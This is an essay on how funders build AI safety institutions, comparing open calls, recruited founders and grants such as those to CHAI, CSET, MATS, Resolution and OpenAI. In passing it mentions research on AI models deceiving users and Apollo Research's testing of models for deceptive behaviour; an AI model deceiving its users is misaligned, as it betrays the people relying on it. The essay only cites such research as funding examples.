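Open funds should support ideas that a list of topics leaves out, but it is hard to show how often they do, because a rejected or discouraged idea may get funded elsewhere. The clearest example is MATS, which Coefficient first funded as a students' side project. As a training program, it would have fitted none of the 21 research areas in the 2025 call. A funder running a topical call could still have funded MATS through another kind of call, but one that relied only on lists of research questions could easily have missed one of its best early grants.

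### Relabeled projects and unknown applicants

The main fault of topical calls is that applicants can relabel work they would have done anyway. Raymond Fosdick conceded this at the Rockefeller Foundation in the 1930s. Myers gives another reason to expect relabeling, since the scientists most likely to apply are those whose work already fits the topic.

This is sometimes harmless. If a researcher already studies how AI models deceive their users, and a grant pays for three more people to work on it, the funder gets what it wanted. The funder loses only when the project would have gone ahead at the same size without the grant, or when the work isn't really relevant to the topic.

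The National Cancer Institute tried to measure part of the problem by using software to score each application for its relevance to the call and its shift in focus. An application with high relevance and a small shift probably came from someone already in the area, while a large shift suggested a newcomer. But the software compared texts, so an applicant could score well on both measures by borrowing the call's vocabulary to relabel the same experiments. Reviewers who know the subject are a better defense, and so is checking what the grantees publish two or three years later.

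Topical calls are useful mainly because people the funder has never met can learn from them that their work is wanted. GiveWell's blog post on meta-research reached one professor this way, and an open fund that names no topics might not have. Open Philanthropy invited people who had "barely thought about" its research areas, and ran the call partly as an experiment to gauge demand. Coefficient gave up this way of finding people it didn't know in AI governance when it closed its call in that field.

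For research that a small team can do, this advantage probably outweighs the drawback, as long as the reviewers are experts and the first application is short. A funder could test this by reporting how many of its grantees had never worked on the topic before and how many were still working on it two years after the grant ended.

Calls are much less suited to creating organizations. A researcher can answer one with a project that fits into an existing job, whereas a founder usually has to leave their job, hire a team and hope for a second grant. People able to build the incident database that Open Philanthropy listed in its governance call may have assumed the call was meant for somebody else.

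## Recruiting founders for organizations the funder wants to exist

If a call for proposals doesn't produce the organization a funder wants, the funder can look for someone to start it. Coefficient Giving headhunts founders to fill gaps its staff have identified.

Two Washington think tanks that began this way have detailed histories. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities analyzes how government budgets affect poor Americans, and the Center for Global Development studies how rich countries' policies affect poor countries. Kahn used interviews and the first funder's archives for *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*, and Soskis interviewed all three founders for *The Founding of the Center for Global Development*. Open Philanthropy commissioned both histories because it admired the two organizations, so the histories are evidence of how recruitment succeeds but not of how often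 it does.

### Finding the gap and writing the brief

In 1981 Congress passed President Reagan's large cuts to programs for the poor. Dick Boone, who ran the Field Foundation in New York, then held several meetings to ask why there had been so little informed resistance and what the nonprofit sector lacked. Reagan had used the budget process, which let one bill change many programs and kept senators from filibustering it. Antipoverty groups knew the committees that usually handled these programs but not how to influence a budget bill. Research institutes such as Brookings were writing long studies of policies already in force.

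Based on the meetings, Boone's associate Robert Stein recommended that foundations spend more on registering low-income and minority voters, and that somebody start a nonprofit to work on both budgets and poverty. The Field Foundation immediately decided to fund the nonprofit. The foundation specified that the work was to give Congress and the press quick, accurate analysis of proposals before they became law, but it let the founder choose whether to start a new organization or take the money to an existing one.

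Ed Scott, who had made his fortune in software, became interested in poor countries' debts through a television documentary in 2000. His first idea was to fly former presidents around the world to lobby for debt relief. In the summer of 2001, he met a group of development experts in Washington. Gene Sperling, who had been President Clinton's economic adviser, told him that the White House had never had anyone to ask for credible information about development. Sperling steered the conversation toward a think tank that would cover the whole subject, and Scott gave up his original idea.

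A gap may exist because an earlier organization failed to fill it. The Overseas Development Council had done similar work for three decades, but it lost the Ford Foundation's support and closed at the end of 2000. Soskis heard several explanations, including too narrow a focus on foreign aid, anxious leadership, and a lack of American interest in poor countries after the Cold War. A new organization could avoid the first two problems, but not the third. Scott was lucky that political interest revived after the September 11 attacks.

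A funder can also overlook people already working on a problem. In late 2025 Coefficient's list of gaps included technology for checking that countries obey an AI treaty. A start-up called TamperSec had been working full-time since September 2024 on a box that detects tampering with AI hardware, partly for this purpose. In a footnote to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser acknowledged that some of the listed areas had seen some activity, though not at the scale or sophistication he wanted. When a group already exists, the funder should first ask whether a larger grant to it would be enough. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for founders, recommends talking to people already working on a problem and invites pitches for new teams at existing organizations.

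If good candidates keep turning down the funder's brief for the same reason, the funder should probably change it. Quick agreement is much weaker evidence of whether the brief is good, because candidates want the money.

### Finding a founder and testing the fit

Boone and Stein considered only one person, Bob Greenstein, who had run the federal food programs before Reagan took office. The Field Foundation already knew his work, and three days after the 1980 election its board president, John Kramer, had phoned to offer him a grant for defending those programs. Greenstein suggested a group modeled on the policy office he had relied on in government, and he was soon running the group with two staff members. When Reagan's budget director previewed the coming cuts, Greenstein took his concerns to Bob Dole, a Republican senator, who asked for short analyses by the next day. Dole then got half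 of the planned food stamp cuts removed.

This was a better test than an interview because Greenstein was already doing the work the new organization would do. His existing work also makes it harder to say whose idea the center was. Demos' *Remembering Richard Boone* credits Boone with the idea and with recruiting Greenstein. Boone and his associates did identify the wider gap, but the organization they wanted was in many ways a larger version of Greenstein's project.

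Scott didn't know any of the likely candidates. Tim Geithner, a former Treasury official, gave him a list of names, and Scott asked people he trusted to vet them. Two advisers recommended Nancy Birdsall on the same day. She was an economist who had held senior posts at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. One of the advisers, Fred Bergsten, ran the Institute for International Economics and had earlier hoped Birdsall would rescue the Overseas Development Council. Before committing to a think tank, Scott paid for a book on debt relief that Birdsall helped write. He read the first draft and pressed for a section on what governments should do next, so the book was also a test of how well he and Birdsall could work together.

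A funder who searches through friends will mostly find people those friends know. If every adviser gives the same few names, those people may be outstanding, or the advisers may all know the same people. Coefficient Giving has been trying to search more widely. In late 2025 it advertised for recruiters to find founders for its program teams. For Project Tailwind, the public call it opened in September 2026, it added talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, more direct outreach, and pitch days with other organizations. A bounty can bring in unfamiliar names, but if payment depends only on whether the founder gets funded, it doesn't reward referrers for judging whether the organization will do well.

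Tailwind can also pay for a trial. Its smallest grants, of $200,000 to $2 million, give founders 9 to 18 months to develop an idea, build a team and check that their approach works. A founder who makes fast progress can apply for more funding after three months. Especially strong candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient aims to decide quickly. This saves time, but a pitch shows much less about how founders would manage people than about how well they explain a plan.

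Even a long trial can miss problems with management. In the center's early years, Greenstein hired promising young people and oversaw most of the policy work himself, so the center often looked like "Bob and his assistants". He later decided he had "gotten it backwards". The center became much more effective after he hired senior people and let them run their own areas. A funder can check for this problem by asking to meet the staff without the founder. If nobody else can explain the organization's priorities, it probably depends too much on the founder.

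### The first grant and early help

The Field Foundation gave Greenstein's center $175,000 for its first year and $150,000 for its second, without formal restrictions. In Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, Karnofsky doubted that grants of this size, even adjusted for inflation, could do as much for such a senior founder today. In November 2001 Scott pledged $25 million. He directed $5 million to Bergsten's institute, which housed the Center for Global Development for its first six months, and the other $20 million to the center itself.

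Scott's pledge helped Birdsall hire people. Todd Moss, a senior fellow at the center, told Soskis that nobody would leave a good job at the World Bank or a university if their new employer might run out of money in two years. The money also let Birdsall refuse work that didn't suit the center. Britain's Overseas Development Institute, by contrast, was funded largely grant by grant and took on mostly projects its funders wanted. If a new organization keeps losing its first choices for senior jobs, or accepts contracts that have little to do with its purpose, its first grant was probably too small or too short.

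A funder can promise several years of money without paying it all at once. Scott paid quarterly, and never more than $5 million a year. In the grant to Resolution, the AI alignment organization that Geoffrey Irving leads, $108 million is the base and another $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A hiring condition protects the funder if good researchers turn out to be scarce, but if it rewards filling posts quickly, a founder with plenty of money may accept weaker candidates to meet it. Greenstein avoided rapid growth, and his center had only 12 to 15 staff after ten years.

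New founders also need help besides money. Boone advised Greenstein and sat on his board. Bergsten's institute gave Birdsall office space, guaranteed the center's first lease and shared its contacts. Ruth Levine, one of the center's first employees, recalled that Scott would call an idea stupid and then tell the staff to go ahead if they wanted to. But he insisted on practical results, and Birdsall sometimes had to defend research with no immediate use. Scott chaired the board until 2014, according to the Center for Global Development's *Reflections and What's Ahead* (2014).

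Even a grant with no formal restrictions gives the funder influence. About a year and a half after the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities opened, Boone offered Greenstein a little extra money to work on taxes. Around the same time, a congressional aide sent Greenstein figures that convinced him the tax code was seriously hurting the working poor. The center later led the campaign to expand a tax credit for low-income workers. Boone's suggestion turned out well, but a founder who depends on one funder may find it hard to refuse a bad suggestion. A founder who asks permission for ordinary decisions, or adopts everything the funder suggests, is probably getting too much help.

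### Bringing in other funders and withdrawing

Boone started looking for other funders during the center's first year. In July 1982 he wrote to foundations around the country to praise its work, and he introduced Greenstein to several of them. That November he warned Greenstein that the next year's grant would be "substantially lower" and that the Field Foundation's board expected the center to find other supporters. Ford, which was much larger and more cautious, waited for the center to prove itself before giving money. By the mid-1980s the center was spending more than half a million dollars a year. The Field Foundation spent the last of its endowment and closed in 1988, so Greenstein would have needed new funders even if Boone had wanted to keep funding the center.

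The Center for Global Development raised $10 million from other funders in its first three years. As that money arrived, Scott and Birdsall agreed several times to slow his payments, and about $3.5 million of his pledge was still unpaid in December 2015. This gave Birdsall a good reason to raise money, because every outside dollar made the pledge last longer. If Scott had permanently cut his support by a dollar for every dollar she raised, she would have gained much less from fundraising.

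The Overseas Development Council shows the danger of losing a main funder before finding a replacement. A funder that stays too long causes less obvious trouble. Other donors may assume that it will always pay, and the organization then never has to persuade anyone else to support it. An early sign is that the first funder's share of the budget hardly falls from year to year.

Karnofsky (2016), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, thought that both Washington funders had used wide personal networks to find a strong leader, then combined flexible money with a lot of personal involvement. He thought they differed most in how much they committed and how crowded their fields were. Scott's center overlapped with other think tanks, including the Wolfensohn Center at Brookings, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2010. A large early commitment may therefore have mattered more to Birdsall, who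 was competing for people and donors in a field where other organizations had failed.

GAVI, the vaccine alliance that the Gates Foundation helped to create, brought together existing bodies such as the World Health Organization and UNICEF. Its success therefore depended more on getting these large institutions to cooperate than on finding one founder.

### Starting from an idea or from a founder

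A funder can choose an idea and then recruit someone to carry it out, or choose a promising person and help them find or develop an idea. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator now called AIM, starts with the idea. Its researchers compare possible new charities and recommend a few, and the incubator then selects and trains people to found them. An incubator that does this repeatedly can learn from its failures in ways that a foundation recruiting one founder can't.

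Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, worked more with founders who had their own ideas. Eleven organizations took part in its pilot program in London in the winter of 2024–25. One founder, Diogo Cruz, had noticed in his research that hardly anyone was testing how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks. Another of the organizations, More Light, protects insiders who speak out, and grew out of its team's experience of threats from AI companies.

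Some of the eleven had already received their first funding when Catalyze introduced them to the public. Eight of them were seeking a combined $4.25 million to $4.8 million, about 3 percent of Resolution's grant. Funding all eight in full would therefore have cost little compared with one of Coefficient's largest grants, though evaluating and advising them would still have taken a lot of staff time. Catalyze's introduction was published too early to show how many of the organizations will last. It would be more useful to check what all eleven are doing two or three years later, including any that closed or abandoned their first plan.

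A funder that starts from an idea is more likely to fill the gap it cares about, but it may struggle to find someone who wants to spend years on the idea. Starting from a founder is likely to bring stronger commitment, but five good founders may all prefer to work on the same popular problem. Tailwind combines the two approaches by listing initiatives that Coefficient wants to exist and also inviting founders to pitch better ideas, because Coefficient expects the very best founders to have strong opinions.

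### Where the ideas for Resolution and Tsimerman's institute came from

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, whose founders seem to have brought their own plan. The founders came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how AI systems learn. They had already worked together and thought their research would progress faster in one organization. In their launch announcement, they proposed to combine mathematical theory, experiments and heavy use of AI to automate research. They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and planned to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

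Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the organization's start to June and the grant announcement to early July. The founders first spoke with Coefficient six weeks before the grant was confirmed, so by late May. Grantmakers could have influenced the plan before it was public, especially since Coefficient encourages grantees to be more ambitious, but the research ideas clearly came from the founders' earlier work.

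It is less clear whether the idea for the independent Mathematical AI Safety Institute came from Jacob Tsimerman, from another co-founder or from a grantmaker. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal in July 2026. At the end of that month, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reported that he was going to join OpenAI because he thought a company developing AI was the best place to work on safety. In September he announced that he was co-founding the institute and would be its scientific director. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation.

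According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will begin its first full research semester in the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2027. Tsimerman co-wrote a paper in 2025 on ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity, so his interest in the problem began well before the grant.

| Organization | Where the idea came from | How the founder became involved | First commitment |
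|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | Boone and Stein, building on Greenstein's earlier project | Funder approached Greenstein | $175,000 |
| Center for Global Development | Sperling suggested a think tank to Scott | Funder approached Birdsall after taking advice | $25 million, including $5 million for the host institute |
| Resolution | Apparently its founders | Founders formed their own team | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
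| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | $10 million at first |

### Commitment, dependence and talent

A common objection to recruiting founders is that people work less hard for a plan they didn't invent, and may abandon it when it runs into trouble. Buhl's experience at an incubator, where a vision proved hard to pass on, supports this. The two Washington founders are evidence against it, since Greenstein was still running his center about 35 years later and Birdsall was still president of hers in 2014. But both had been working on the problem before a funder approached them, and both could reshape the plan. Birdsall had also turned down the job of leading the Overseas Development Council, so she wasn't willing to run just any development think tank. The objection is probably strongest when a funder recruits a capable outsider and expects them to carry out a finished design.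 A funder can easily test for this problem by asking what the candidate would change about the plan, and should worry if they wouldn't change anything.

Dependence on one funder is harder to avoid in AI safety than it was for Greenstein, who needed only a few hundred thousand dollars from other foundations. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at first. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient's grant is larger than the total that either Macroscopic or the Astralis Foundation will give in 2026, so a funder of their size could not easily replace Coefficient if it withdrew. Resolution plans to seek a mix of funders after it has shown results, and its founders hope to raise at least ten times their first target if the research goes well.

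They also expect that new money may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public, which would make them less dependent on Coefficient. But Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could warn the public loudly if it found only obstacles to making AI safe. Donors whose wealth depends on those companies might not welcome such a warning, though some might donate because they share the concern.

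Recruitment can also take people away from useful jobs. Resolution's founders acknowledge that AI safety has too few experienced researchers and that their hiring may worsen the shortage. Irving was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, and some of the team that ran its Alignment Project left with him. According to The Next Web, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has observed that government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States struggle to keep staff. A large grant to people leaving one of these institutes presumably makes retention harder, even if those people do better work elsewhere.

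Resolution's founders answer, reasonably, that researchers in separate organizations may exchange ideas only every six months, which leaves time for very few exchanges if AI far more capable than people arrives within a few years. They also plan to share tools with other groups and give away a small part of their grant. Whether the gain exceeds the loss depends on what Resolution produces and on whom the government institute hires to replace those who left. Tsimerman's institute is more likely to add people to the field, because it aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. If he gave up the OpenAI job to start it, though, the work he would have done there counts as a loss.

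The timing meant that the founders of the two Washington centers gave up unusually little. Greenstein was about to lose his government post because of the election, and Birdsall was restless at the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. A funder looking for a founder might therefore start with people whose jobs are ending or who already want to leave, since they give up less and are more likely to say yes.

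## AI safety institutions that began with a large funder

Resolution and Tsimerman's institute are too young to have results. Coefficient Giving's older grants, made under the name Open Philanthropy, have had years to succeed or fail. One helped launch a research center at Berkeley, another helped launch a think tank in Washington, and a third secured a board seat at OpenAI. Another recipient, the training program MATS, started very small. A founding grant of millions of dollars doesn't prove that the funder designed the institution, because the founder may have brought the whole plan and needed only the money.

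### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Russell had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

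It is unclear whose idea the center was. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and that they began discussing a center more concretely after it made AI risk a major priority for 2016. The funder had its own reason to want a center, because its research on the history of philanthropy suggested that successful field builders very often funded new academic centers. But it had little need to search for a leader, since the case for the grant rested largely on Russell.

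Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources for his and his students' research, including $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust spread over ten years. He had already committed most of this money or soon would, and he didn't plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year, between half and three-quarters of the $1.5 million to $2 million he expected to spend in the first year. In the longer term, he planned for roughly $7 million a year.

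The grant named topics that the center might study without requiring any of them. The main one was value alignment, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to earn a reward that programmers specify. For example, a household robot using the inverse method could see a father turn down the music whenever the baby falls asleep and infer that quiet matters at those times. Russell's group also planned to study harder problems, such as how to learn from people who act inconsistently and how to weigh one person's values against another's.

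Later grants followed the center's needs. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a partner organization to hire engineers for CHAI, after conversations with professors and students convinced its staff that the center could make more progress with engineering help. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The main renewal, in January 2021, provided almost $12 million over five years to expand research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. It more than doubled the yearly amount and gave the center nearly a decade of support from one funder.

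When it made the first grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast that the center had a 50 percent chance of spending at least $2 million a year within two years and having a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The renewal suggests that the staff were satisfied, but the test was lenient because the funder chose the judges. CHAI's students and papers have added to the field's supply of researchers and ideas, as the funder hoped, but it is unknown how much of this Russell and his colleagues would have done on smaller grants.

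### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security. Open Philanthropy recommended the money to start it in January 2019, a five-year grant of $55 million, ten times as large as CHAI's first. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

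Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. The funder expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI, and it thought national security officials often cared too much about being technologically ahead and too little about accidents and arms races. It called the grant its best chance for some time to address one of the most important gaps it knew of. It credited Matheny with assembling the team but did not say who first proposed a think tank. Helen Toner, one of the founding staff, had worked at Open Philanthropy advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI, so the idea could have come from either the funder or the founding team.

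Placing CSET at Georgetown University gave it useful connections and student labor. Georgetown said the center would combine expertise in AI with the university's extensive networks in security policy. By the time of the center's 2021 funding increase, more than 70 Georgetown students had worked on CSET reports as research assistants, according to The Hoya, the student newspaper.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it might be too early to give useful advice because so little was known about advanced AI, and that drawing officials' attention to the subject could lead to harmful early regulation. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny, CSET's founder, left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August the funder gave CSET another $38.9 million. Together with $8 million from January 2021, this brought CSET's total from the funder to about $102 million.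 Either CSET had become less dependent on Matheny than the funder had feared, or the funder was reluctant to let such a large investment fail.

#### What CSET produced and how freely

By the time of the 2021 increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research, and former employees were working at the National Security Council and in Congress. CSET (2026) reports that in 2025 its researchers testified to House and Senate committees and examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards related to AI. These are good signs that officials find the work useful, but they don't show that it made policy safer, and CSET chose which successes to list.

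CSET's *Funding Policy* states that questions from policymakers and the staff's own judgment determine its research agenda. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, said the funding let researchers pursue important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. CSET and Murdick both have an interest in appearing independent, but the research supports their statements. Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, yet much of CSET's work was about keeping up with China, and in 2025 it held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Open Philanthropy would probably have chosen a different title if it had controlled the agenda. The evidence could also mean that Open Philanthropy got less of the work on accidents and arms races than it had wanted.

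Nearly all of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy, which is still the only donor to have given more than $10 million. Other donors have arrived slowly. Six have given between $1 million and $10 million, including Google's charity, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a typical later grant of $275,000 for one year, made in October 2024. Open Philanthropy is not on CSET's list of donors who made gifts in 2025, probably because its existing grants were meant to last through that year. The gifts on that list look modest compared with a budget that had averaged well over $10 million a year, and CSET may now face the funding cliff that foundations feared for MacKenzie Scott's recipients. Its new supporters also have conflicts of interest, since Google and Nvidia, a small donor, both have a direct interest in AI policy.

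### The dispute over influence in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which treated CSET as one part of a larger network. Open Philanthropy had also funded the RAND Corporation, where Matheny had become chief executive, and other think tanks. In 2022 it had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office working on AI or biosecurity.

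Some critics objected to the network's influence on Congress's priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. If so, funding that reorders its priorities could matter a great deal.

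Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that it supported many people who didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program didn't select for belief in long-term AI risks or pursue particular policies. But an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity. A program can tilt toward its funder's views without any instructions, because people who share those views are more likely to apply.

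Other critics thought the money benefited AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board. Raji and others argued that licensing advanced AI, which several people in the network favored, would protect the leading companies from competition. Levine replied that such rules would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

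The founding of CSET is poor evidence for the financial charge, since Open Philanthropy made the grant two years before Anthropic existed. A later episode is more complicated. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows from government records that Matheny, after moving to the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that technology companies were using such arrangements to influence the Biden administration from the inside.

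Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff. The records also show that the federal government repaid Georgetown for his salary each month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his time in government. Horizon, by contrast, paid the salaries of its fellows in Congress. A company's approval of a policy is very weak evidence that the company caused it. The Examiner itself noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

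That last point also makes the general criticism hard to dismiss. If a funder picks capable people whose views it likes, pays for their institution, and they then move into government, its own opinions gain weight, even if everyone involved is sincere and independent. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, called the influence covert, but this fits the CSET grant badly because Open Philanthropy had published the amount, its reasons and its doubts in 2019. Former congressman David Skaggs's narrower objection fits Horizon better. He thought that paying congressional aides through an intermediary suggested an attempt to hide where they came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

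Disclosure would help officials judge the advice they get, but it wouldn't give them advisers who hold other views. Coefficient Giving, itself the funder, argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that policy groups need several sources of money because each source affects how others see them, and that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their funding from one donor. CSET, by contrast, began with most of its funding from one donor. Zwetsloot and some critics agreed that the problem arises partly because Washington employs too few people who understand the technology and so depends on whoever offers to pay for them.

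### MATS and the student side project

MATS pairs people who are new to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months. Berger says it began as a Stanford students' side project that received $250,000 in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a grant of that size from December 2019, but it went to two professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". They planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series. If this is the grant Berger meant, the funder was paying for a place where interested students could meet, and the training program came out of it later.

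Larger grants followed as the work grew. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which had absorbed Luby and Edwards's activities. Its support for MATS seems to have begun that November. According to Berger, the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy provided about $1 million for the next cohort, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors in the summer of 2022, according to MATS. The fellows spent five weeks online and eight weeks in Berkeley doing their own research under a mentor. By May 2025 the program was receiving $23.6 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*.

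The funder never had to predict any of this. It could start with a small grant, see whether students came and researchers would teach them, and give more each time. CSET couldn't have started that way, because Matheny, like Birdsall, had to hire senior people away from secure jobs. Small first grants therefore suit work that a few people can begin part-time.

MATS also produced founders, whom Coefficient's grantmakers have had to search for elsewhere. In testimony that MATS publishes, an alumnus writes that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, almost certainly wouldn't exist without the program. Founders need to know and trust one another, and MATS participants could watch each other work for months before committing to anything. A funder might fill more gaps by supporting several such programs than by approaching candidates one at a time, though it would have less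 control over which gaps the graduates chose to fill.

MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. This figure overstates the effect of the training by an unknown amount, because the program admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, according to Berger, and those it admits were probably on their way into the field already. No one seems to have counted the small student grants from the same years that produced nothing lasting. MATS shows that an unplanned project can become one of a field's main institutions, which is a good reason for a funder to keep accepting applications. But a funder can't tell from this one case how many such projects it would have to support to find another.

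### The OpenAI grant

The most disputed grant paid for influence over an existing organization. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. As part of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

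Open Philanthropy said openly that the case for the grant depended on the partnership more than on whatever the money would buy. Its argument had four steps:

1. If AI able to transform society arrived within about 20 years, work on its risks would matter much more than usual.
2. In that case, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on safety.
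3. Nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with a leading developer would be more useful than any particular line of research.
4. A director who visited about once a week could encourage technical safety research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

The second step has held up well, since OpenAI became one of the world's leading AI companies. The dispute is over the fourth. In early 2018 OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its directors, but outsiders can't see what he changed. Defenders of the grant say he made room for safety and governance in the leadership's discussions, and that it is hard to trace the effect of any one director.

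Criticism of the grant began within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money was not meaningful to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later critics added that OpenAI had sped up AI development and left the world less time to prepare. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal. One commenter on Muehlhauser's 2026 appeal for grantmakers called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what went wrong.

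The money probably did little to speed OpenAI up. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company, more than 400 times the grant, and OpenAI had other supporters from the start. A critic therefore has to argue that Open Philanthropy's endorsement mattered, perhaps by persuading safety-minded researchers to work there or by making the company look more careful than it was. Both this effect and the benefits Open Philanthropy hoped for are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

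A better-documented problem is that Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI as one of the two most promising organizations. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this and also consulted other AI labs and safety groups. Still, a funder that wants a close partnership with an organization will often get its best information from friends there, who are poorly positioned to advise against it.

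### Comparing the four

| | CHAI | CSET | MATS | OpenAI grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea | Unclear; Russell and the funder discussed it | Unclear; the funder had identified the gap | Students | OpenAI sought money; the funder proposed the partnership |
| Leader | Russell, around whom the funder built its case | Matheny, who assembled the team | Students at first | OpenAI's existing leaders |
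| Open Philanthropy's share of early money | Half to three-quarters of expected first-year costs | Nearly all | Unknown | A minority |
| Who set the agenda | Russell and colleagues | CSET's staff | Mentors and fellows | OpenAI, with Karnofsky on the board |
| Main result | Research and trained students | Reports, briefings and staff for government | Several hundred trained researchers, new organizations | Influence of unknown size |

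None of the three large grants involved a funder inventing an institution and hiring someone to run it. Russell and Matheny were already prominent in their fields, and both then had broad freedom. Open Philanthropy designed most of the OpenAI deal, which is also the grant most often called a mistake, but a single case could easily be bad luck.

The four are too different to rank. CSET's founding grant was 220 times as large as the grant Berger credits with starting MATS, and there is no sensible way to say how many trained researchers a congressional briefing is worth. Comparing the two also introduces survivorship bias, because MATS is on the list because it grew, while the funder would have recorded CSET whether or not it grew.

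The sources are also weak on the most important question here, which is who first proposed each institution. Open Philanthropy wrote its grant pages to explain its decisions, and staff at Berkeley, Georgetown and OpenAI reviewed the pages about their own founding grants before publication. Pages that both sides approved are unlikely to report a disagreement about whose idea it was. Coefficient could create a better record by publishing the outcomes of all forecasts like the one in the CHAI grant, along with who first proposed each project. Outsiders could then compare the results of its own ideas with those of its applicants' ideas.

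## DARPA program managers and focused research organizations

After helping to launch CHAI and CSET, Open Philanthropy left the research to the people who ran them. DARPA, the US defense research agency, keeps much more control through its program managers. The US government founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent technological surprises.

DARPA had just over 100 staff and a budget of about $3 billion when Erica Fuchs studied its methods in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010). Fuchs interviewed 50 program managers, professors and company researchers who had worked on four technologies for computer chips. Two of the four had already reached mass production, so the interviews are better evidence of how managers work than of how often they succeed.

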